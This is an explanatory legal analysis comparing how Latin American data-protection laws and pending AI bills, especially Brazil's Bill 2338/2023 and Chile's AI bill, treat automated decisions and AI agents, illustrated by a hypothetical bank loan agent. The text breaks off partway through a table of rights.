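# How Latin American AI bills treat autonomous agents and automated decision-making

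## What are automated decisions and AI agents, and which laws and bills are at issue?

Banks, employers and public bodies in Latin America use software to make or prepare decisions about people, such as who gets a loan or a job interview. Data-protection laws already give people some rights against such decisions. Legislators in Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Mexico and Argentina are also debating laws specifically on artificial intelligence (AI), and Peru has enacted one. The Brazilian bill dates from 2023 and the main Chilean text from 2024, before companies began handing whole tasks to AI agents on any significant scale. Whether these texts cover such agents depends largely on how they define a few terms.

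### Decisions, systems and agents

An automated decision is a decision that software produces about a person, such as refusing a loan or closing an account. It is *solely* automated when no human takes a meaningful part in it. Many data-protection rights apply only to solely automated decisions, and lawyers can dispute what counts as a meaningful part.

An automated decision does not require AI. A bank that uses a spreadsheet formula to turn down everyone who earns less than a fixed sum makes automated decisions. Chile's government put a typical definition of an AI system before Congress in May 2024, in the Ministerio Secretaría General de la Presidencia's *Mensaje de S.E. el Presidente de la República* (2024), which contains a bill and the reasons for it. Article 3 defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from the input it receives, for explicit or implicit objectives,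 how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. This is narrower than automated decision-making because the system must infer how to generate its outputs, but wider because those outputs may be predictions, content or recommendations as well as decisions. Systems may differ in how autonomous they are and how far they adapt after deployment.

The definition covers systems that "infer", so it probably excludes the spreadsheet formula, which only applies a rule that an employee wrote. It includes a model that has learned from the records of past borrowers, and also a program that writes poems, even though that program makes no decisions about people.

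An AI agent is software that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing actions and using tools with little human direction. ("Agent" here never means a person or a company.) Article 3 of the Chilean bill contains 25 definitions, but none of an agent. The drafters' explanatory message lists autonomy, along with speed and opacity, among the features of AI that strain traditional regulation. But the drafters treated autonomy as a property that any AI system may have to some degree, and did not give it a separate category.

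Three products that a bank might use show how the terms come apart.

A credit score estimates how likely a person is to repay a loan. Whether it amounts to an automated decision depends on how the bank uses it. A loan officer who weighs the score against payslips and a conversation with the applicant is making the decision, but if the bank refuses everyone below a cut-off, the decision is in effect automated.

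A chatbot that answers mortgage questions on the bank's website is an AI system because it generates content. It can mislead a customer badly, but as long as it only answers questions, it makes no decision about the customer.

An agent may contain both a scoring model and a chatbot, but it differs from them by working in a loop. It takes a step, checks the result and chooses the next step accordingly. An agent processing a loan application might query a credit bureau, find that a payslip is missing, ask the applicant for it, recalculate, and then make an offer. No employee has fixed that sequence in advance, and the steps may differ for the next application.

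### A bank's agent and its clerk

Suppose a bank uses an agent of this kind to handle small personal loans. The agent collects an applicant's data, decides whether to lend, negotiates the interest rate and repayment period by chat, and transfers the money. A clerk at the bank must approve each case before it becomes final. The clerk approves 1,000 cases a day, spending a few seconds on each.

A clerk who spent an eight-hour day only on approvals could give each case just under 29 seconds. At five seconds per case, the whole day's approvals take about 83 minutes. Five seconds is enough time to read a name, an amount and a recommendation, but not to check where the data came from or what the agent told the applicant in the chat. A human has formally approved every loan, but it is hard to see what the approval adds. If it counts as meaningful human involvement, the decision is not solely automated,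 and the applicant may lose rights that apply only to solely automated decisions.

Human review and human oversight are different from the clerk's click, though easily confused with it. Human review is a person's right to have a human re-examine an automated decision, as when a refused applicant asks the bank to look again. Human oversight is a duty to let people monitor, correct or stop a system while it runs. The Chilean bill of 2024 requires the makers of riskier systems to design them so that technically trained people can oversee them, in proportion to the risk. The clerk may well lack both the training and the means to stop the agent halfway through a negotiation.

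The bank's case also involves several acts that a lawyer would treat separately. Gathering the applicant's records is processing of personal data. Granting or refusing the loan is a decision. The chat may produce a contract, and the agent could use it to pressure an anxious borrower into accepting bad terms. The transfer can send money to the wrong account. A single statute rarely covers all of these acts, and a rule written for the decision may miss what the agent did before and after it.

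### A right for the person, or duties for the company

Data-protection law gives people claims against organisations that use their personal data, for example to learn what data an organisation holds or, in some countries, to contest an automated decision. The person affected, such as a refused loan applicant, has to make the claim. The advantage is that nobody needs to classify the bank's software beforehand, because the applicant has the same right whether a formula or an agent made the decision. The weakness is that applicants must know that software made the decision and think a complaint is worth the trouble. Most of these claims can also be made only after the decision.

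Risk-based AI law places duties on the company that builds an AI system or puts it on the market (the developer) and on the company that uses the system in its own activity (the deployer). In the example, the bank is the deployer, and a software firm that sold it the agent is the developer. Under the Chilean definitions, a bank that builds an agent for its own use would be both, because putting a system into service includes doing so for one's own use. The duties apply whether or not any applicant complains, and many apply before there are any applicants.

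How heavy the duties are depends on what the system is for. The Ministerio Secretaría General de la Presidencia took this approach expressly from the European Union's AI Act, and article 5 of its bill has four tiers:

- **Unacceptable risk.** The bill bans these systems. One example is software that scores people on their social behaviour or personal traits in a way that leads to unjustified discrimination.
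- **High risk.** Companies may sell and use these systems if they follow mandatory rules, among them continuous risk assessment, record-keeping and human oversight.
- **Limited risk.** These systems carry a minor risk of manipulation, deception or error because they interact with people. The main duty is to make clear to people that they are dealing with a machine.
- **No evident risk.** This tier, which other laws call minimal risk, takes in everything else. Only general principles apply, such as non-discrimination and respect for privacy.

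Brazil's bill also sorts systems by level of risk. According to Brasil de Fato (2024), the level depends on an assessment of each tool's impact on human life and fundamental rights, and each level has different rules. In Brazil, the prohibited tier is called "excessive risk".

The bank agent's chat looks like limited risk, and the bank would have to disclose that customers are talking to a machine. The loan decision could be high risk. Article 7 of the Chilean bill sets a general test for high risk, which is a significant risk of harm to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment or consumers' rights. It leaves the list of high-risk systems to the science ministry, which would issue it later on a proposal from an advisory council. The Senate's summary of the bill, as relayed by CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado proyecto de ley que regula los sistemas*, mentions stricter obligations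 in education, employment, health and public order, but not credit. A bank could therefore argue from the 2024 text that its agent is high risk, but it couldn't be certain.

The wording is also unclear about software that does several things at once. Article 5 opens by classifying *uses* of AI systems, but the descriptions of the tiers refer to *systems*. If the tiers apply to uses, the bank's agent can be in one tier when it chats and in another when it decides. If they apply to systems, the bank would have to find a single tier for the whole agent, presumably the strictest that applies. The description of high risk also mentions "autonomous" AI systems (*sistemas de IA autónomos*), but this probably doesn't settle how agents are classified. The text contrasts these systems with safety components of products, so "autonomous" most naturally means "stand-alone", describing a system that is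 a product in its own right rather than part of a car or a medical device.

Assigning a system to a tier also requires knowing what the system is for. The Chilean bill defines a system's intended purpose by what the developer states in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. This definition works better for a program sold for scoring loans than for general-purpose AI, meaning a model or system that can do many different tasks and is not built for one use. For example, a developer may describe its product as an office assistant, and a bank may then use it for lending. The bank, as the deployer, knows the use that creates the risk, while the developer knows how the system works.

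The two techniques can coexist, and Chile's 2024 bill would have linked them by having the new data-protection agency enforce the AI rules as well. The government's reason was that every AI system runs on data.

Chile's present government, however, wants to drop the risk tiers. In October 2026 Science Minister Lincolao was preparing a more flexible text without them, according to Cooperativa's *Lincolao llama a dejar el miedo en debate de la IA* (2026). The government has since filed that text. Olmos and Rivera (2026), in *Ministra Lincolao sobre indicación sustitutiva al proyecto de ley de IA*, describe it as a framework law that would let companies develop and use AI without prior authorisation and leave penalties to other statutes. The bank's obligations would then again come mainly from data protection, consumer and banking rules.

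### Bills, statutes and regulations

A bill is a proposal before a legislature, and it binds nobody. A statute is a law that the legislature has passed and the state has promulgated. A regulation, in the Latin American sense of *reglamento* or *regulamento*, is a set of detailed rules that the executive issues to carry out a statute, and it must stay within the limits of that statute. The Chilean list of high-risk systems would be a regulation of this kind. (The European Union uses the same word differently: its AI Act is formally a "regulation", but it is legislation that binds directly in every member state.)

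A statute may also exist for some time before it takes effect, as with Chile's Law 21.719 on personal data. According to Senado de Chile's *Protección de datos personales* (2026), a Senate committee on 20 October 2026 backed a proposal to delay the law's entry into force by a year, to December 2027. The proposal would give companies and public bodies more time to prepare without changing the law's obligations.

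An AI bill can still be amended or rejected after one chamber of congress passes it, although press reports often say at that stage that the country has "approved" an AI law. In Brazil, the Senate passed Bill 2338/2023 on 10 December 2024. The official record, Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023), shows that the text went to the Chamber of Deputies on 17 March 2025 for review under article 65 of the Constitution. Under that article, the Chamber can pass the bill and send it to the president for signature or veto, reject it and end the matter, or amend it and return it to the Senate, which must consider the changes. In July 2026, Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported that the Chamber would not vote until after that year's elections. Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada*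 (2026) reported that the bill was still under discussion there on 1 October, with 37 other proposals attached to it.

A preliminary vote in Chile can mislead in the same way. Legislators first vote on the "idea of legislating", meaning whether to have a law on the subject at all, and settle the articles later. A Senate committee gave that approval unanimously around the start of November 2026. CNN Chile reported that the committee had waited in vain for the new text the government had promised. The government filed it on 4 December as a substitute amendment (*indicación sustitutiva*), which replaces the whole bill, so the four tiers in the bill that the committee voted to proceed with may not remain.

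The table lists the main AI law or bill in each country and its stage on the date shown. Bills may have moved since, especially those with older dates.

| Country | Main AI text | Stage | Date of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Bill 2338/2023 | Passed by the Senate; under discussion in the Chamber of Deputies | 1 October 2026 |
| Chile | Bill on AI systems, robotics and related technologies | In the Senate; government has filed a substitute amendment | 4 December 2026 |
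| Colombia | Senate Bill 043 of 2025 | Filed by the government | July 2025 |
| Mexico | Several proposals, including constitutional amendments to let Congress pass a general AI law | Before Congress; no general AI law enacted | 2025 |
| Argentina | Several competing bills | Before Congress; none enacted | 2025 |
| Peru | Law 31814 of 2023 and its regulation | Statute enacted; regulation issued | September 2025 |

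## What can people already demand when software decides about them?

An applicant whom the bank's agent turns down can already have rights without an AI law. Brazil, Argentina, Mexico, Uruguay, Ecuador and Peru have data-protection rules on automated decisions, and Chile has enacted one that is due to take effect in 2027. Colombia relies on more general rights. What applicants can demand varies considerably between countries. Several of the rules cover only fully automated decisions, so the applicant could lose the right because the clerk quickly approved the agent's decision.

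### The European model

Most of these rules borrow from European law, now set out in article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives the example of an online credit application being refused automatically. Companies may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on a contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Article 15 also entitles the person to meaningful information about the logic involved.

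Under guidelines that European data-protection authorities revised in 2018, companies cannot avoid these requirements by having a person rubber-stamp the software's decisions. Human involvement has to be more than a "token gesture", and the person involved needs the authority and competence to change the decision. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar view in April 2023, in a case that drivers brought against the ride-hailing company Uber. Uber had deactivated their accounts for alleged fraud and argued that employees had examined the cases. The court found that the employees' role was little more than symbolic.

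In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice extended article 22 to companies that only supply a score. SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, calculates how likely people are to repay and sells the results to lenders. After a lender turned someone down, that person asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA outlined its method, withheld how it weighted the factors as a trade secret, and argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it to grant or refuse a contract. Without this rule, the bureau would owe no explanation, and the lender would usually be unable to give one.

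In February 2025, the court ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied to the customer's data. Handing over a formula would not be enough, but showing how far different personal data would have changed the result might be. A company that claims trade secrecy must submit the material to the data-protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation.

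Authorities have also imposed fines. In 2025 Hamburg's data-protection authority fined a financial company €492,000 because its software had refused credit-card applications from people with good credit standing and the company had not properly explained the refusals when the applicants asked.

### The Latin American rules side by side

The table compares the main provisions. "Contract" in the fourth column means that the exception covers decisions needed to enter into or perform a contract with the person, which could include most loan decisions.

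| Rule | Decisions covered | Solely automated? | Exceptions | What the person can demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil, Law 13.709, art. 20 | Those that affect the person's interests, including credit profiles | Yes | None listed; trade secrets limit the explanation | Review, though not necessarily by a human; information on criteria and procedures |
| Chile, art. 8 bis, inserted by Law 21.719 (from 15 October 2027 under the delay Congress approved) | Those with legal or significant effects | No such requirement | Contract, consent, law | Not to be subject to the decision; explanation, human intervention and review even under an exception |
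| Argentina, Law 25.326, art. 20 | Court rulings and administrative acts that assess human conduct | Yes | None | Nullity |
| Argentina, Resolution 4/2019 | Those with harmful legal effects or a significant negative impact | Yes | None listed | Explanation of the logic |
| Uruguay, Law 18.331, art. 16 | Those with significant legal effects that evaluate personality, including creditworthiness | Yes, for the right to challenge | None listed | Challenge; information on the criteria and the program |
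| Ecuador, data-protection law, art. 20 | Those with legal effects or that infringe fundamental rights | No; partial automation is enough | Contract, legal authorisation, consent, no serious impact | Reasoned explanation, criteria, data sources, challenge |
| Peru, Law 29733, art. 23 | Those with legal or significant effects that evaluate personality or conduct | Must rest only on data processing | Contract, including negotiation; public-sector recruitment | Not to be subject to the decision; a chance to defend one's view |
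| Mexico, private-sector data law of 2025, art. 26 | Automated evaluation with unwanted legal effects or a significant impact | Evaluation "without human intervention" | Legal obligation | To object and have the processing stopped |
| Colombia | No specific provision | – | – | General rights of access, correction and complaint |

Only Argentina voids the automated decision itself, and only when a court or public body made it. A right to an explanation is more common. Only the Chilean text expressly provides for human review, and nobody there can use it yet. European law treats such review as a minimum when a company relies on a contract or on consent.

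### Brazil: review, possibly by another machine

Brazil's general data-protection law, the Lei Geral de Proteção de Dados (LGPD), lets companies make automated decisions and gives people a remedy afterwards. Article 20 (Câmara dos Deputados, *Lei nº 13.709*, 2018, consolidated official text) lets people request review of decisions based solely on automated processing of their personal data. The decision only has to affect their interests, which is a lower threshold than the European one. The article expressly covers decisions that define someone's personal, professional, consumer or credit profile. A refused loan applicant therefore easily meets the threshold, and the bank cannot avoid review by citing a contract or consent.

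The applicant can also request clear and adequate information about the criteria and procedures behind the decision. Silva and Cruz treat this as a right to an explanation, separate from the right to review. The company can withhold commercial and industrial secrets. If it does, Brazil's data-protection authority, the Agência Nacional de Proteção de Dados (ANPD), may audit the processing for discrimination, but it doesn't have to, and an audit doesn't by itself give the applicant the missing explanation.

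Borrowers had some of these rights before the LGPD. Brazil's 2011 law on positive credit records gives people listed in such a register the right to request review of exclusively automated decisions and to learn the main elements of the risk analysis. The Superior Tribunal de Justiça (STJ), the highest court for non-constitutional matters, accepted credit scoring without the consumer's consent in its Precedent 550, but consumers may ask which personal information went into the score and where it came from.

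The LGPD originally guaranteed review by a human, but a provisional measure of December 2018 removed the requirement that the reviewer be human. When Congress converted the measure into a statute in 2019, legislators tried to restore the requirement as a third paragraph of article 20, but President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed it. According to Presidência da República's *Mensagem nº 288* (2019), human review of every solely automated decision would make the business models of many companies, especially start-ups, unworkable. It would also interfere with credit-risk analysis and reduce the supply of credit to consumers, according to the message.

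The vetoed paragraph was less rigid than this objection suggests. It left the details to an ANPD regulation that would take account of a company's nature and size or the volume of its data processing. ANPD could presumably have given a small start-up lighter duties than a large bank. Congress nevertheless upheld the veto on 2 October 2019. *Congresso aprecia veto sobre revisão de decisões automatizadas* (2019), a notice from the state data-processing company Serpro, explained that another machine may therefore carry out the review. Two years later, Wimmer and Doneda's *"Falhas de IA" e a Intervenção Humana em Decisões Automatizadas* (2021) described a growing number of countries that recognised a right to human intervention. Brazil had rejected a requirement for human review, although the AI bill now before the Chamber of Deputies would restore a form of it.

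Article 20 still doesn't specify what a review must consist of. If the bank ran the same data through the same model, it would get the same answer, which hardly counts as a review. Using a second model, or checking for missing and mistaken data, would be closer to one. ANPD could settle the point by regulation, but its published work has so far been mostly preparatory. In a technical note on its AI consultation, ANPD (2025) said the law requires it to regulate article 20, and placed the project on its agenda for 2025–2026. In another note, ANPD (2025) enforcement staff proposed including data subjects' rights and AI among the inspection priorities for 2026–2027. By May 2026, ANPD (2026) staff were preparing a consultation on the agenda for the following two years.

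Rules from ANPD would still help only applicants who realise that software refused them. Data Privacy Brasil (2026), a research organisation, objected that a guide for Brazilian users of AI assumes an informed and active user. The group's examples include a digital bank that refuses credit and a job platform that rejects a candidate.

### The driver whom an app removed

In June 2024, the STJ applied article 20 to a ride-hailing driver in REsp 2.135.783, a case about whether a platform could permanently remove a driver without prior notice or a chance to respond. According to its case-law bulletin (STJ, 2024), the court reasoned that the information behind a removal is personal data, so the LGPD applies and drivers may demand review of automated decisions that define their professional profile. The court read this right together with constitutional rights, which also apply between private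 parties, and concluded that the platform must tell drivers why it suspended them and allow them a defence.

The court noted that a platform can be liable for harm among its users, so it may suspend a driver immediately, before hearing their defence, if the act is serious enough, such as sexual harassment, racism or assault. If the platform still finds a breach of its rules after hearing the driver, it may make the removal permanent, and the driver can go to court. At least one appeal panel has since relied on the ruling to uphold a removal where the platform had notified the driver and reconsidered the case internally.

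The ruling helps drivers more on procedure than on outcome. It adds a right of defence, which article 20 does not expressly contain and which means more than having a program recalculate the result. However, the case is weak authority on what "solely" means, because the bulletin's summary does not discuss how much of the suspension was automated. A bank could also argue that refusing a new customer is different from cutting off someone's existing source of income.

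### Chile: the strongest text, not yet in force

Law 21.719 adds a new article, 8 bis, to Chile's 1999 data-protection law. The Diario Oficial (2024) published the new law on 13 December 2024, and it takes effect on 1 December 2026. Article 8 bis gives people a right to object to, and not to be subject to, decisions based on automated processing that have legal effects for them or significantly affect them. It closely follows GDPR article 22 but leaves out the word "solely".

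The exceptions also follow the European ones, which are contract, consent and legal authorisation. They weaken protection less in Chile, because a company relying on any of them must still secure the person's rights to an explanation, to human intervention, to express a view and to request review. A bank may make an automated decision if it needs one to conclude a loan contract, but it must still give a refused applicant all of these rights.

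No applicant can use the article yet. The new data-protection agency should have been operating by 1 June 2026, according to *La difícil implementación de la ley de protección de datos personales* (Marusic, 2026), and associations of large companies cited its absence when they asked for a delay. Congress chose 15 October 2027 as the new start date, slightly earlier than the date a Senate committee had backed, according to 24 Horas' *La ley se posterga, pero los riesgos siguen* (18 November 2026). A day later, El Mostrador's *Cámara aprueba postergar Ley de Protección de Datos Personales* (2026) described the bill as ready to become law. The postponement takes effect only once it is officially published, and the government had to publish it before 1 December to keep the old start date from applying.

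In the meantime, Chilean borrowers have two narrower protections. The 1999 law allows commercial-risk predictions to use only objective information about a person's late payments and dishonoured debts. If a financial company refuses a person, the consumer protection law entitles them to written reasons based on objective conditions. This second right applies whether a formula, an AI agent or a branch manager made the decision.

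### Argentina and Uruguay: judging a personality

Article 20 of Argentina's Law 25.326 of 2000 bars courts and public bodies from basing a ruling or administrative act that assesses human conduct solely on computerised processing that produces a profile of the person's personality. A ruling or act that breaches this rule is void and cannot later be made valid. The article resembles a provision in France's 1978 data law but, unlike that provision, does not cover private decisions. A private bank can therefore use software to refuse a loan without breaching article 20, while a welfare office that used the same software might have its decision annulled.

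Argentina's regulator, the Agencia de Acceso a la Información Pública, partly filled this gap in Resolution 4/2019, which interpreted people's existing right to access their data as including an explanation of the logic behind a solely automated decision, if the decision has harmful legal effects or a significant negative impact on them. This does apply to private companies. But the resolution doesn't entitle people to a review of the decision or make the decision void, and since it interprets a statute, a court could read the statute more narrowly. Under article 26 of the law, credit bureaus must also tell people, on request, which assessments of them the bureau passed on in the previous six months, and to whom.

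Uruguay's article 16 is a related provision and is more useful to a borrower, because it lists credit among the aspects of personality that an automated evaluation might cover. It also applies to decisions by private parties. People may challenge a decision based solely on data processing that defines their characteristics or personality, and can then demand information about the evaluation criteria and the program used. The right to information about the program goes further than most of the region's laws, though the article does not specify how much a company has to reveal about how the program works.

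These older texts cover only evaluations of the *person*. A loan refusal based on someone's payment history probably qualifies in Uruguay, because the law there expressly mentions credit. An automated decision about a transaction, such as blocking a transfer because the destination account looks suspicious, may not be covered if it involves no judgment of the customer's personality.

### Ecuador, Peru and Mexico: where the exceptions bite

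Ecuador's 2021 data-protection law covers the broadest range of decisions, because Article 20 applies to any based "solely or partially" on automated evaluations. People can ask for a reasoned explanation, the evaluation criteria, and the types and sources of the data. They can also submit observations and contest the decision. Companies cannot use mass standard-form contracts to make customers waive the right in advance. When a company first informs someone of a solely automated decision, it must also tell them about the right, which addresses the problem Data Privacy Brasil raised.

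The exceptions narrow these rights considerably. The right does not apply to decisions necessary to conclude or perform a contract, and Ecuador, unlike Chile, does not expressly preserve the rights to an explanation and a challenge in that case. A bank would probably argue that it must assess an applicant before it can conclude a loan contract. The applicant could reply that the assessment does not have to be automated. The outcome would decide whether people applying for ordinary loans can use Ecuador's generous list of rights.

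Peru's Law 29733 of 2011 gives people a right to "objective treatment", which protects them from significant decisions based only on data processing meant to evaluate their personality or conduct, whether or not that processing is automated. But the right doesn't cover decisions made while negotiating, concluding or performing a contract, even if they aren't necessary for the contract. Someone refused a loan can therefore only defend their point of view.

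In March 2025, Mexico replaced its private-sector data law and moved supervision from an autonomous institute to a government ministry. The right to object in Article 26 of the new law covers automated decisions. People can have a company stop processing their data if the processing is automated, evaluates them without human intervention, and has either unwanted legal effects or a significant impact on them. The law lists economic situation, reliability and behaviour among the aspects evaluated.

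The right to object is poorly suited to someone who wants a loan, because a bank that stops processing the applicant's data cannot lend to them, and the article does not expressly oblige the bank to have a person decide instead. It is more useful to someone who wants a company to stop profiling them. The article also gives no right to an explanation of the result, though applicants can use the general right of access to find out what data the bank holds about them.

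### What Colombia has instead

Colombia's general data-protection law, Law 1581 of 2012, has no article on automated decisions. It lets people see and correct their data, ask how a company has used it, and complain to the regulator, the Superintendencia de Industria y Comercio. A separate 2008 law on financial data is more relevant to the bank's case. Lenders must weigh credit-bureau reports together with other factors, and may not refuse an application solely because of a negative report. These rules apply whether software or an employee makes the decision.

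The regulator's August 2024 guidance on AI, Circular 002, requires companies that process personal data in AI systems to check that the processing is suitable, necessary, reasonable and proportionate. If they are unsure about possible harm, they must either not go ahead or take precautions, and they must complete a privacy impact study before any high-risk processing. These duties could improve the bank's agent before it handles any applications, but they don't give a refused applicant a new right to contest the result.

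In ruling T-323 of 2024, Colombia's Constitutional Court reviewed a case in which a judge had questioned ChatGPT while deciding whether an autistic child's family should be exempt from health-care fees. The Court let the judgment stand because the judge had reached a decision before turning to the chatbot, and it held that AI may not replace a judge's own reasoning. The bank's clerk, by contrast, sees a finished recommendation before approving it.

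### Does the clerk's approval defeat the applicant's rights?

Suppose the agent recommends refusal, the clerk approves it after five seconds, and the bank tells the applicant that a human made the decision.

Under the GDPR the bank would probably lose the argument, because the clerk does not look at the relevant data and probably has little real power to change the outcome. The *SCHUFA* ruling also weakens the bank's case, most directly if an outside company supplies the recommendation, because the score can then count as the decision even though a human at the bank acts on it. Latin American courts are not bound by the GDPR or the ruling, but they can use them to interpret rules that came from the same source.

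In Chile and Ecuador the clerk's click should make little difference. A decision can be based on automated processing even if a human signs it, and Ecuador's law expressly includes partial automation. The bank would do better to rely on the contract exception, which may be a complete defense in Ecuador. In Chile the bank would still have to provide human intervention, and it might argue that the click counts. That argument is weak because article 8 bis also lets applicants express their view and request review, and this applicant has had no chance to do either.

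The rules in Brazil, Uruguay and Peru, and both Argentine rules, refer to what a decision is based on. This wording helps applicants even when a clerk issues the refusal, because if the clerk added no information or judgment, the software's output is still the only basis for it. A bank would answer that the clerk was free to disagree. Evidence of how often clerks do disagree would help a court assess that answer. It would be plausible if they overturned 80 of 1,000 recommendations, and much less so if they overturned none in a year. In Peru and Argentina, winning this argument would gain an applicant little against a private bank, because Peru exempts contracts and Argentina offers only an explanation.

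Mexico's phrase "without human intervention" describes the *evaluation* of the person. The agent had finished evaluating the applicant when the clerk saw the case, so the applicant could argue that the clerk's click, though literally an intervention, came too late to matter. Without that argument, Mexico's wording would look the easiest for a bank to avoid. A 2011 regulation under Mexico's previous law was clearer, referring to decisions in which no natural person's assessment takes part. In Colombia the question doesn't arise, because no right depends on the degree of automation.

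In Brazil, a bank can argue that the right to review under article 20 does not apply if a human briefly approved the decision, even if that approval was purely formal. If the right does apply, the bank may assign the review to software, because article 20 does not guarantee a human reviewer.

The applicant also has to prove what happened inside the bank, but only the bank knows how long the clerk spent, what appeared on the screen and how many recommendations clerks reject. In a suit for damages, a Brazilian judge may reverse the burden of proof if the claim is plausible or the evidence is too hard for the applicant to obtain. A simpler first step is to ask the bank, under article 19 of the LGPD, for a full statement of where the data came from, which criteria it used and why it processed the data. The bank must answer within 15 days, subject to trade secrets. This duty applies however much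 or little the clerk did, so the applicant avoids the argument over "solely".

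## How would Brazil's AI bill govern automated decisions?

Bill 2338/2023 would give people affected by high-risk AI systems stronger rights than article 20 of the LGPD does. They could ask for a human reviewer, and their rights would also cover decisions that are not solely automated, so a clerk's quick approval of a system's decision would not take those rights away. But senators took credit scoring off the high-risk list before they passed the bill, so a refused loan applicant might not have these rights.

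### Which systems the bill covers

The text that Senado Federal (2024) approved on 10 December 2024 defines an AI system much as the Chilean bill does, with content among the possible outputs. It covers chatbots more clearly than Senator Rodrigo Pacheco's original draft of May 2023, available in English as AGORA's *Brazil Federal Senate Bill of Law No. 2338, of 2023* (2023), which tied the definition to particular techniques and did not list content.

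A bank that replaced its agent with a fixed spreadsheet formula would therefore probably fall outside the bill, but article 20 of the LGPD would still apply because it does not depend on the use of AI. The bill also exempts private non-commercial use by individuals, national defence, research and testing before release (except tests under real conditions), and services that only store or transport data.

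Most duties fall on AI actors (*agentes de inteligência artificial*), the bill's term for developers, distributors and deployers. A company's role can change. If a bank buys an AI office assistant and uses it for lending, article 18 treats the bank as a developer because it has changed the system's purpose. Some senators wanted a company to be treated as a developer only if it substantially changed the system itself. Senator Eduardo Gomes, the rapporteur who drafted the Senate's final text, disagreed. In *Complementação de Voto*, a report to the Senate's AI committee dated 3 December 2024, he reasoned that a new purpose can by itself change how risky a system is.

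The bill names two risk tiers. Article 13 bans systems of "excessive risk", and article 14 lists high-risk uses. Other systems are subject only to general duties and basic rights, apart from separate rules for general-purpose and generative AI. Article 14 sorts systems by "purposes and contexts of use", which avoids an ambiguity in the Chilean text. The bank's agent could therefore be high risk when it decides on a loan but not when it answers questions about opening hours.

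Article 13 bans some forms of manipulation, autonomous weapons, and systems for producing child sexual abuse material. It also bans live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions for police work. Its ban on social scoring applies only to public authorities, so a private bank could still rate customers on their social behaviour without breaching this article.

The bill also bans systems that assess people's traits or past behaviour to estimate their risk of committing crimes. The ban is not limited to the police, so read literally it could include a bank's fraud model, which is probably further than its drafters meant to go. But article 14 lists similar profiling by administrative authorities as high risk, which implies that it is allowed. Regulators or courts would have to decide which systems the ban covers.

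### Is a loan decision high risk?

The 2023 draft listed 14 high-risk uses and the Senate text lists 12. Several entries also became narrower, as the table shows.

| Field | 2023 draft | Senate text |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | Hiring, promotion, dismissal, allocation of tasks, monitoring of performance | Hiring, promotion, dismissal, assessment of performance; task allocation not mentioned |
| Credit | Ability to take on debt, and credit ratings | Not listed |
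| Education | Access to institutions; evaluation and monitoring of students | Admissions where the system is a determining factor; decisive assessments; monitoring, unless only for security |
| Health | Health applications generally, including diagnostic aids | Aids to diagnosis and procedures that pose a significant risk to physical and mental integrity |
| Justice | Systems that help judges investigate facts and apply the law | The same, if individual freedoms and the democratic rule of law are at risk; administrative tasks excluded |
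| Vehicles | Autonomous vehicles that may endanger people | Autonomous vehicles in public spaces that may pose a significant risk to people |
| Essential services | Eligibility for essential public and private services | Largely unchanged |

The remaining entries in the Senate text cover critical infrastructure, emergency calls, crime analysis, official investigations, emotion recognition and border control.

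In May 2024, the consumer group Idec called the absence of credit scoring from the bill's high-risk list a legislative gap and asked senators to add it (Idec, 2024). The approved text still omits credit scoring from the list.

A loan applicant could argue that lending falls under the entry for essential services, which expressly includes private ones. The argument is plausible for someone who needs credit to pay rent or keep a small business open. The bank could respond that the 2023 draft listed credit separately, which suggests that the entry for essential services was never meant to include it. Senators kept that entry but dropped the one for credit, so they arguably chose to leave credit out. The bank's reading seems slightly stronger on the text, but a regulator could overturn it.

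Even a listed use is not high risk if the software is an intermediate technology that neither influences nor determines the decision, or if it performs only a narrow procedural task. This exception would cover a program that sorts payslips by date. A bank could not easily use it for an agent that advises a clerk to refuse an application, because if the clerk accepts that advice within five seconds, the agent has clearly influenced the result.

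### Who classifies a system

Under Article 12, an AI actor may carry out a preliminary assessment, a simplified self-assessment of a system's risk, before releasing or using the system. The 2023 draft made this assessment compulsory and required developers to keep a record even when they concluded that a system was not high risk. The Senate text requires it only of developers of general-purpose and generative AI. For everyone else it is good practice, which a regulator may reward with a lighter penalty or faster certification.

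The change matters most in doubtful cases such as credit. A bank whose lending system is in fact high risk must meet the duties even if it never assessed the system, but a regulator investigating a complaint may then find no record of why the bank considered itself exempt. The digital-rights network Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2025) asked the Chamber to make the assessment compulsory again.

Each sectoral authority, the federal body that already regulates an industry, would then draw up a precise list of high-risk systems in its market. The Central Bank would presumably do this for banks. A developer or deployer that disagrees may petition the authority and attach its preliminary assessment. ANPD would publish the combined list and issue general guidance, and could reclassify an individual system after hearing from the company.

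The authorities may also classify a new use as high-risk if it meets at least one of ten criteria. Several of these criteria would fit lending, such as a high potential for material harm or unlawful discrimination, or a significant effect on vulnerable groups. Before adding a use, the authorities must allow public participation, analyse the impact of the regulation and hear from the affected industries. They must also give companies time to adapt.

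Gomes wanted the list to stay open to keep it from becoming outdated, and argued that a closed list would unfairly favor companies whose risky uses were not on it. His reasoning helps the loan applicant because it undermines the claim that regulators are barred from restoring what senators removed, though the applicant would still have to wait for a regulator to act.

### What an affected person could demand

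The Senate text gives some rights to people affected by any AI system but limits the most useful ones to people affected by high-risk systems. The 2023 draft did not make this distinction. This table compares both versions with current law.

| Right | LGPD art. 20, today | Senate text, any AI system | Senate text, high-risk system | 2023 draft, any AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information that AI is involved | Not in this article | Yes, about interactions with AI | Yes, plus how to exercise one's rights | Yes, in advance |
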